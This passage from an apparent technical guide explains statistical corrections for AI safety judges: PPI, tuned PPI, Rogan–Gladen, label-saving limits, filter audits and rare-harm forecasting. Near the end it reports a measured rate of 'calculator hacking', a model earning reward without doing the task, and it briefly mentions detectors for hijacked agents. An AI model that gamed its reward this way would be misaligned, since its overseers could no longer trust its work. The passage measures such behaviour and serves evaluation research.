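Here *n* is the number of human labels, D is the share of responses on which the judge and people disagree, and B is the judge's bias. With D at 5.9% and B at 3.25 points, the margin is ±2.4 points. PPI does better than Rogan–Gladen partly because it estimates a single net error and avoids dividing by J, which would magnify any mistake.

PPI assumes almost nothing about the judge, but the labelled responses must be a random sample from the test. The calibration set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses does not meet that requirement. The judge flags 45% of that set and people label 50% of it harmful, so using it for PPI would add 5 points to the raw score, raising it from 12% to 17%.

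*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI to measure search quality at Amazon, using as few as 100 human-labelled queries with 10,000 unlabelled examples. In very small samples, however, the judge may agree with every human label by chance. PPI then makes no correction and treats the judge as perfect, although agreement on 30 out of 30 responses is compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to the labelled set, one a false alarm and the other a missed harm, and disclosing them.

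PPI can also be worse than ignoring the judge. If the specificity in the example were 0.90 instead of 0.95, PPI's margin would be ±3.2, compared with ±2.8 for the human labels alone.

### Tuning the correction

Tuned PPI, or PPI++, avoids that loss by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

*corrected rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (raw score on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled sample)*

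This is the human estimate alone when λ is 0 and ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The best λ is the harmful share among flagged responses minus the share among passed ones, all divided by 1 + *n*/N. In the example, 62% of flagged responses and 1.5% of passed ones are harmful, so λ is about 0.58.

An unlucky sample shows why a partial correction works better. Suppose the judge flags 56 of the 400 labelled responses, or 14%, but flagged only 12% of the large set. People find 40 harmful responses among the 400, and the judge flagged 35 of them.

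- The human labels alone give 10.0%, which is too high because the sample has too many flagged responses.
- Ordinary PPI gives 12% − (14% − 10%) = 8.0%. It treats the eight extra flagged responses as if they had added eight harmful ones to the sample, when on average they would have added about five.
- Tuned PPI gives 10% + 0.58 × (12% − 14%) = 8.8%, close to the true rate of 8.75%.
- Rogan–Gladen, using the error rates in this sample, gives 7.6%.

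The variance with the best λ is:

*variance = R(1 − R)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]*

The first part is the variance of the human labels alone. The second part is the reduction from using the judge, which depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

*ρ² = J² × R(1 − R) ÷ [F(1 − F)]*

This comes to 0.48 in the example, and the margin is ±2.0. The reduction is never negative, so in large samples tuned PPI is never worse than using the human labels alone. In practice the evaluator estimates λ from the same labels, which can introduce a small bias when there are few labels.

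In large samples, tuned PPI is equivalent to averaging the human estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same random sample, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The weighted average of 10.0% and 7.6% is about 8.9%. Rogan–Gladen alone uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of randomly chosen responses that were harmful, which is useful evidence about the true rate.

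### Maximum likelihood with limits on the judge's error rates

Another approach, maximum likelihood, chooses the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make all the human and judge labels most probable. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels its estimate has the same large-sample variance as tuned PPI. In the unlucky sample it also gives 8.8%.

Shen and colleagues add limits on the judge's error rates. Their constrained version first uses the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate, a range with a 75% probability of containing it. It then finds the best fit with both rates inside their ranges. The ranges narrow as human labels accumulate.

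In the unlucky sample, the ranges are roughly 79% to 92% for sensitivity and 4.7% to 7.5% for the false-positive rate. The unconstrained fit is inside both, so the constrained estimate is also 8.8%. The ranges would change the estimate only if the large set moved the fitted error rates far from those in the labelled sample.

This method accepts a little bias in return for less random error. Shen and colleagues tested it on the SafeRLHF responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Its mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A similar gain in the example would reduce the margin from ±2.0 to about ±1.9. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few labels.

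These gains come from experiments, and the theory behind them is incomplete. The proofs cover error rates fixed at a single value, but the method uses ranges estimated from the same labels it reuses in the fit. A range too narrow to include the true error rate can also bias the result. For a safety decision, tuned PPI's simpler guarantee is probably worth more than 0.1 points of margin.

### Comparing the methods

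The table compares the methods by how many random human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Human labels used | Margin (points) | Equivalent human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | ±0.6, around the wrong value | None |
| Rogan–Gladen, equal split | 200 harmful, 200 harmless | ±3.6 | 240 |
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 400 | ±3.0 | 348 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | ±2.8 | 400 |
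| PPI | 400 | ±2.4 | 516 |
| Tuned PPI | 400 | ±2.0 | 748 |

Tuned PPI saves the equivalent of about 350 human labels. At the earlier illustrative prices, those labels would cost about $1,740, while grading all 10,400 responses with the judge costs about $104.

Chen and colleagues prove that, given a random calibration sample from the same test, PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* makes a weaker claim, that the calibration-based approach is "often, though not always" more reliable. If the evaluator has chosen the calibration set some other way, or the model under test has changed, which method is better depends on which of the judge's properties have stayed the same.

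The gap is largest for weak judges, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of 2,000 responses, Rogan–Gladen intervals for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. Tuned PPI intervals were also typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. All the simulated judges had error rates of 20% to 40%, so the benefit would be smaller for a good judge.

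They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a random 10% of those votes for calibration. Across 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for tuned PPI. Because a preference rate must lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals rule out little of the possible range.

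Tuned PPI saved little or no labelling here either. Each calibration sample had only about 41 to 49 votes, which alone would give a conventional 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46 on these comparisons, so they added little information to the votes.

### Calculating the saving before labelling

An evaluator can estimate the saving in advance with a formula that Arawjo recommends:

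*equivalent human labels = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/total responses)]*

With 10,400 responses in total, including 400 with labels, and a ρ² of 0.48, the result is 748. Before any labelling, the evaluator has to guess ρ² from an earlier check of a similar judge, or try a range of plausible values.

Grading more responses with the judge soon stops narrowing the margin of error. With a million responses graded only by the judge instead of 10,000, the margin in the example would still be about ±2.0. A developer who wanted a margin of ±1 would need about 3,070 human labels without the judge and about 1,580 with it, however many responses the judge graded.

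Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.6 on average. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to be worthwhile. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels per condition, but that is far too few for most safety tests. At a true rate of 8.75%, 30 responses would contain only two or three harmful ones.

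A judge can agree with people often and still save no human labelling. If 10% of responses are harmful and a judge flags 10% at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time, but its ρ² is zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² can be zero at any agreement rate that is at least 50% but below 100%.

### Where Rogan–Gladen beats human labels

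Lee and colleagues worked out when their corrected score has lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, assuming a random calibration set and unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4% for the correction to reduce variance, and even then the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels |
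|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6.3% to 93.7% |
| 99% | 1.0% to 99.0% |

Lee and colleagues then placed seven judges on this map, using Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B. They report that none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers.

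The Chatbot Arena result is weaker evidence about safety judges than it may seem. In the MT-Bench study, two people agreed on only 81% of comparisons without ties, so a judge would struggle to match individual votes 85% of the time. People may agree more often about harm if they have a clear rubric, and newer judges may do better than the ones in the study.

A judge that fails this test can still be useful. Tuned PPI averages the human estimate with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which can improve on the human estimate even when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse. The two estimates have equal variances when ρ² is 0.5, and averaging them then halves the variance. With unlimited judge labels, Rogan–Gladen therefore beats the human estimate exactly when tuned PPI would save more than half of the human labels. None of the seven judges on Chatbot Arena could have saved that many.

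### Why correction often saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that many judges can never save more than half. Their theorem covers yes-or-no scores and has these conditions:

- The evaluator has a random sample with both human and judge labels, and a separate random sample with judge labels only.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate whatever the judge's error rates are.
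- The correction uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts or responses.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's score.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so even with unlimited judge labels, no correction can improve precision more than doubling the number of human labels would. Tuned PPI with the best λ has the lowest variance of any unbiased correction, so a different formula can't beat this limit.

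In a safety test, the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe, so the last condition means that the judge's overall error rate is at least as high as the model's harmful rate. For example, the limit applies if 2% of the model's responses are harmful and the judge mislabels 5% of responses. Whether the limit applies has little to do with which of the two is more capable. A weak chatbot that refuses nearly everything could have a harmful rate of 0.1%, and a much more capable judge could still mislabel more than 0.1% of responses.

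The condition holds, and so the limit applies, when no more than half of the judge's flags are right. The judge's errors are its missed harms plus its false alarms, and the harmful responses are its missed harms plus the harms it caught. Missed harms count towards both totals, so there are at least as many errors as harmful responses when there are at least as many false alarms as caught harms.

This also gives a short way to see why the theorem is true for a judge that is better than chance. Let P be the share of flags that are right. The squared correlation can be written as:

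*ρ² = [(P − R)/(1 − R)] × [(sensitivity − F)/(1 − F)]*

The first bracket can't exceed P, and the second can't exceed the sensitivity. Evaluators can therefore quickly check how large ρ² could be, because it is at most P times the sensitivity. If P is at most one half, ρ² is too. For Anthropic's self-assessment in the earlier example, only about 7% of flags were right and the sensitivity was 78%, so ρ² would be at most 0.06 and the judge could add no more than about 6% to the effective number of labels.

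### How close real judges come to the limit

Dorner and colleagues measured the greatest possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by using one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when the best models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

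Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the gain was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI when it uses these probabilities.

Those models are now old, and grading MMLU was as hard as answering it, because the judge had to know the answer. Safety grading can be easier, because a judge can often recognise a harmful response without being able to write one. The theorem doesn't depend on the age of the models, but easier grading can push the judge's error rate below the model's rate of harmful responses, and then the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

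### What a better judge changes

The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer errors than the model gives harmful responses. Dorner and colleagues show that if the ratio of errors to harmful responses is ε, with ε no more than 1, PPI can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. A judge can therefore replace nine-tenths of the human labels only if it makes at most one error for every five harmful responses. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, the judge can mislabel at most 0.4% of all responses.

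This is a ceiling, and the actual gain can be much smaller. In the example of 10,000 responses, the judge mislabels 5.9% and the model's harmful rate is 8.75%, so ε is 0.67 and the ceiling is about 3.0, but the actual gain is a factor of 1.9. The next table gives this factor for two judges with unlimited judge labels.

| True rate | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.99 |
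|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 8.75% | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 8.7 |

The better judge would save most of the labelling in a test of attacks that often succeed. If the true success rate is 25%, 100 human labels with this judge are worth about 960 without it. The same judge would save much less labelling in a test of a model's ordinary behaviour, where harm is less common.

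The evaluator may also save labels by dividing responses into groups, labelling some of each and correcting each group separately, especially if the judge is much more accurate in some groups. When Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in MMLU, the gain within a subject still rarely exceeded two. It never reached two when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but it did in 6 subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

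The limit also does not apply if a developer already knows the judge's error rates from other data. The theorem assumes that the evaluator must learn those rates from the new labels, and most of the new labels are needed for that purpose. If thousands of labels from earlier models had already established the rates, Rogan–Gladen could estimate the true rate in the example to within ±0.8 points without any new labels, provided the judge made mistakes at the same rates on the new model.

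## Estimating rare harms

A margin of ±0.8 points is small compared with a harmful rate of 8.75%, but many serious harms occur in fewer than 1% of responses. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.5%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 100,000 responses, 500 are harmful, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless responses, or 2%. The raw score is therefore 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate, and only 18% of the flagged responses are harmful.

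This judge would give a completely harmless model a score of 2.0%, so the only evidence of harm is the difference between 2.0% and 2.44%. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can cancel that difference. If the evaluator assumes a rate of 2% but the true rate is 1.5%, the raw score will be about 1.94%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction will give an estimated harmful rate slightly below zero.

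### The labels a correction needs

Suppose the developer wants to know the true rate to within ±0.25 points, with 95% confidence. The standard error must then be 0.25 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.128 points. Assume that the judge has graded an unlimited number of responses and that the developer knows its sensitivity exactly, so the only uncertainty left is about its specificity. Rearranging the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives the number of harmless responses that people must label:

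*harmless labels = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ (J² × standard error²)*

*= 0.995² × 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ (0.88² × 0.001276²) ≈ 15,400*

If people label a random sample and the developer ignores the judge, the number is much smaller:

*random labels = true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ standard error² = 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.001276² ≈ 3,100*

At $5 a label, the correction costs about $77,000 and the random sample about $15,000. The correction needs five times as many labels because it has to measure a false-positive rate of 2%, four times the rate of harm. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the correction would need fewer labels than the random sample only if the judge's false-positive rate were below about 0.4%.

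Tuned PPI does only slightly better than either. The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.16, so even with unlimited judge labels, tuned PPI would need about 2,600 human labels.

### How often a flag is right

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. It equals the sensitivity times the true rate, divided by the raw score, so it falls as harm becomes rarer even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

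| True rate | Precision of the flags | False alarms per harmful response caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 222 |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples hides this problem, because the same judge would have a precision of 98% on it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect bad citations in papers, calculates the precision these tools would have in realistic use. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct.

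Precision also depends on which harmless cases the judge evaluates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 11.7% if the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all chosen to be difficult. A developer that measures precision on easy chats may therefore get far more false alarms on topics such as medicine or security, where harmless answers look more like harmful ones.

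### Using the judge as a filter

A judge with a precision of 18% is a poor measuring instrument, but it has still put 450 of the 500 harmful responses into a pile of 2,440. The developer can use it to decide what people should read:

1. The judge grades all 100,000 responses and flags about 2,440.
2. People check every flagged response and find the 450 harmful ones.
3. People also check a random 3,000 of the 97,560 responses that the judge passed.
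4. The developer adds the harm found among the flagged responses to an estimate of the harm among the passed ones.

If people find no harm in the 3,000, the judge may still have missed some. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the share of passed responses that are harmful. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding no harm in 3,000 responses drawn at random is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. More generally, after *n* random checks with no harm found, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

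A share of 0.1% of 97,560 responses is about 98. The total is therefore between 450 and 548 harmful responses, or 0.45% to 0.55%.

But an audit that found no misses would be somewhat lucky. The judge actually missed 50 responses, so a sample of 3,000 will contain 1.5 of them on average. The next table uses exact 95% upper limits to show how the range widens with each miss found. The last column gives the chance of each result for this judge.

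| Misses found in 3,000 | Upper limit on harm among passed responses | Best estimate of the total | Range for the total | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.45% | 0.45% to 0.55% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.48% | 0.45% to 0.60% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.45% to 0.65% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.55% | 0.45% to 0.70% | 13% |

Each of the 3,000 responses stands for about 33 passed responses, so each miss adds about 33 to the best estimate. A developer could therefore meet a limit of 0.6% with no misses and exceed it with two. It should set the audit size and release rule before anyone reads the sample. Extending the audit only when the first result is bad would make a false release more likely.

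#### Why the filter gets more from each label

The filter uses 5,440 human labels, which would cost about $27,000. Its estimate of the model's underlying rate has a typical margin of about ±0.09 points, compared with ±0.19 points for the same number of labels on random responses. Matching the filter's margin with random responses would take about 23,000 labels.

The factor-of-two limit that Dorner and colleagues proved assumes that people label a random sample, so it doesn't apply here, where the filter selects the responses most likely to be harmful. The same judge therefore saves about 16% of the labels when the developer uses it to correct a score, and more than three-quarters when the developer uses it to select which responses people read.

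#### What the range assumes

The audit measures the judge's misses directly, so the filter doesn't require any assumption about the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses, people would find about eight misses in the 3,000 on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,000.

The rule of three assumes that the 3,000 checked responses are a random sample of the passed responses and are effectively independent. If the test has only 100 prompts and the model answers each one 1,000 times, the passed responses to one prompt may be nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless. The 3,000 checks would then provide much less information than the rule implies, so the developer should treat prompts as the unit of sampling.

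The range also depends on the human labels being correct. If readers wrongly labeled one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, the audit would gain three false "misses" on average, and the best estimate would rise from 0.45% to 0.55%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. Harmful responses labeled as harmless are harder to find, because people who have read hundreds of harmless responses may stop paying attention. Mixing flagged and passed responses and hiding the judge's verdicts would keep readers from knowing which responses the judge had flagged.

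The rule of three helps little with much rarer harms. If 10 of the 100,000 responses were harmful, the judge would flag about nine of them along with 2,000 false alarms. If an audit of 3,000 unflagged responses found no misses, the estimated harm rate would range from roughly 0.01% to 0.11%, and the top of that range is eleven times the true rate. Lowering the upper limit on missed harm to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks, which would cost $150,000.

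#### Sampling by risk

A yes-or-no flag doesn't show whether the judge came close to flagging a response it passed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses risk scores to help estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Each day the company draws a random sample in which popular and risky-looking posts have a higher chance of selection. It then weights each sampled post by one over its chance of selection, so the risk score affects the precision of the estimate without biasing it. A safety evaluator could sample responses for human review in the same way.

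Pinterest has a language model label the sample, so false positives are a problem here too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore tune the prompt to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. They are also suspicious of sudden increases in the measured rate, because labelling errors mostly raise it when violations are rare. As a rule of thumb, they correct the published rate once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the published rate.

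### Reducing false alarms at MagicSchool

When false alarms outnumber real harms, a developer may want to make the judge stricter about what it flags. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 judges that each check for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving a truncated answer (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*). It made the change after the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model gave a different verdict on 94% of those failures. In one incident, upgrading a judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the answers.

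The team made three changes. It chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that judges should flag only failures that are clear or dominate the response. For most of the judges, it counted a response as a failure only if all of several runs, up to five, flagged it.

The team compared the old and new judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. Of the old judges' 4,002 flags, 24 were right (0.6% precision), compared with 43 of the new judges' 88 flags (49%). The team also wrote a second synthetic set of 570 severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them. Some of the old judges missed a few, and the one for mathematical errors caught only 73%.

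The improvement is large, but the 49% figure may be lower on new cases because the team had tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. It also combines all kinds of failure. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for truncated or malformed responses, which are easy to recognise. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were wrong. About a third of the other 38 flags, which include those from the safety judges, were correct.

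#### What the synthetic set cannot show

Each judge was tested on between 12 and 79 severe failures. By the rule of three, a judge that catches all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to about 25%, and one that catches all 79 could have a miss rate of up to about 4%. Rohlfs and colleagues use a slightly stricter interval, which gives lower limits on sensitivity of 73.5% and 95.4%.

Those limits apply only to failures like the ones in the set. The team designed each case to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones, and some of the models that wrote candidate cases also served as judges. A perfect score on such cases is weak evidence of how well a judge would detect subtle failures or ones nobody thought to write.

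Requiring unanimous runs could widen this gap. Suppose a judge flags an obvious failure 99.9% of the time and a subtle one 80% of the time. If runs are independent, five runs will unanimously flag the obvious failure 99.5% of the time but the subtle one only 33%. Detection on the synthetic set would still be almost perfect while the judge missed about two-thirds of the subtle failures.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not measure sensitivity to failures in real use. They accept the trade-off because these judges only help analysts decide which product problems to investigate. They say the unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that moderates conversations directly.

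### Forecasting harms too rare to appear in a test

Some harms are too rare to estimate even with a filter. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses will give about 1,000 in a billion, but by the rule of three, evaluators would have to check three million responses and find none dangerous to show that the rate was no higher. Wrongly releasing a model may also do the most damage when the harms are this rare.

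Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast them from a smaller test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. The method uses the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a refusal in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a large deployment:

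1. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. The evaluator converts each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. For the ten highest scores, the evaluator plots the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and fits a straight line.
4. The evaluator extends the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

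Extreme value theory, a result from statistics, gives reasons to expect the line to be roughly straight for many kinds of data. If the line is straight, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. If the evaluator had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would probably have shown no harm.

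#### Reported accuracy

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small groups of queries to forecast the worst query in larger groups. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were.

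The average error over that wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute error. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

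The largest deployments in these tests were only about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. The method is meant for deployments of billions of queries from people who may change their behaviour, so it has to extrapolate further than in the tests and under less favourable conditions.

### How judge error enters a forecast

Most of these experiments did not use a judge. The team calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword from it. This calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it would miss answers that gave the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers and counted those that contained the keyword. That rule would also count an answer that used the keyword in a warning.

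A judge could recognise harmful answers however the model phrased them, but its false alarms would distort the forecast. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, none of the answers is harmful, and the judge flags 2% of them at random. About 15 queries will have six or more flags by chance. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then all appear to be at least 6%, and the line fitted to them will reflect only the judge's errors. The evaluator can have people check the flagged answers for the top ten queries, which would be only about 65 answers here. If a query drops out of the top ten after checking, the query that replaces it needs checking too.

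Random misses matter less than systematic ones. A judge that misses a random 10% of harmful answers lowers every elicitation probability by a tenth, which hardly matters when forecasts are often off by a factor of ten. But if the judge consistently misses one kind of harm, the queries that produce it will never reach the top ten, and the forecast will extrapolate from the wrong queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the keyword with a judge. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, has the judge grade the answers, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. Neither the weighting nor taking more samples corrects for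 the judge's false alarms. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate settles at about eleven times the true value.

Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error, and one of their main results shows how accurate it has to be. They put each of 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one answer that the judge called harmful for 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when they took only the model's most likely answer. A judge with a false-positive rate of only 0.013% could produce that 74% by itself, if its mistakes were random. For Olmo 3 7B, the result was 17.9%, which suggests that the judge's random false-positive rate on that model's answers was at most about 0.002%, though its rate on Llama's answers could be different.

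### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Anthropic method on real user prompts labelled toxic in the public dataset WildChat. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, and more than ten times for nine of the eleven models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

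No judge was involved, so these errors come from the extrapolation alone. One cause is that a test can miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. The line is then fitted only to the scores of ordinary prompts, which may give no information about the rare ones.

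The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage in some ways, because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than in any of the original tests, and the figures are for the deployment size where each model did worst. In a separate check with one small model and a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000. A developer therefore can't correct for this by adding a standard safety margin, because the direction of the error can change with the size of the test.

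OpenAI tested a more direct kind of forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took conversations that users had had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI graded that model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. When a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Overall, though, they were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

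The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward without doing the task properly. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, such as how tools behaved. OpenAI considers traditional targeted tests better for rare but severe harms.

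The same judge graded both sets of responses, so a close match would show only that the forecast had predicted the judge's score. The score of 1.7 per 100,000 in the simulation shows that the judge raised very few false alarms for calculator hacking there, because false alarms count toward the score, but not how many cases it missed. To establish that missed cases were no more common than the 35.2 per 100,000 the judge found after release, people would have to check about 8,500 random responses the judge had passed and find no calculator hacking in any of them.

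## Comparing models when the judge's errors differ between them

A developer that calls its new model "safer than its predecessor" is comparing two rates of harmful output, usually measured by the same judge. As the earlier example of two variants showed, the scores can rank the models in the wrong order if the judge's false-positive rate differs between them by half a percentage point. A difference in the judge's sensitivity can also reverse the ranking.

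Suppose the old model gives harmful responses 3% of the time and the new one 4%. The new model produces long transcripts, and the judge misses harmful responses more often in those.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3% | 4% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm caught | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| False alarms | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected raw score | 3.7% | 3.4% |

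With 100,000 responses from each model, the 95% interval for the difference between the scores is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points in the new model's favour. The developer would announce an improvement even though harm had risen by a third.

When the false-positive rates are equal, the order reverses if the ratio of the J values exceeds the ratio of the harmful rates. Here J is 0.89 for the old model and 0.59 for the new one, a ratio of 1.5, while the harmful rates differ by a factor of 1.33. A difference in J can therefore easily create the appearance of a modest improvement, but not of a large one.

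### Why one judge has different error rates

A judge usually isn't told which model it is grading, but its error rates can still differ between models because some transcripts are harder to grade and one model may produce more of them. Suppose the judge catches 95% of short harmful transcripts and 45% of long ones, whichever model produced them. If 10% of the old model's harmful transcripts are long, the judge's sensitivity for that model is 0.9. If 70% of the new model's are long, its sensitivity for the new model is 0.6.

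Running the judge several times doesn't fix this. Taking the majority verdict of three independent runs would raise sensitivity on short transcripts to 99% but lower it on long ones to 43%, because the judge is wrong more often than right on the long ones. The gap in sensitivity between the models would grow from 30 to 34 points.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4o judge reversed the experts' ranking of two models on some sets of tasks. The study compared judges with experts on 1,302 recordings of AI agents using websites, mainly on whether the agent had completed its task. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. The order also flipped on WorkArena++, where the experts' figures were 18.4% and 13.8% and the judge's were 11.5% and 14.9%.

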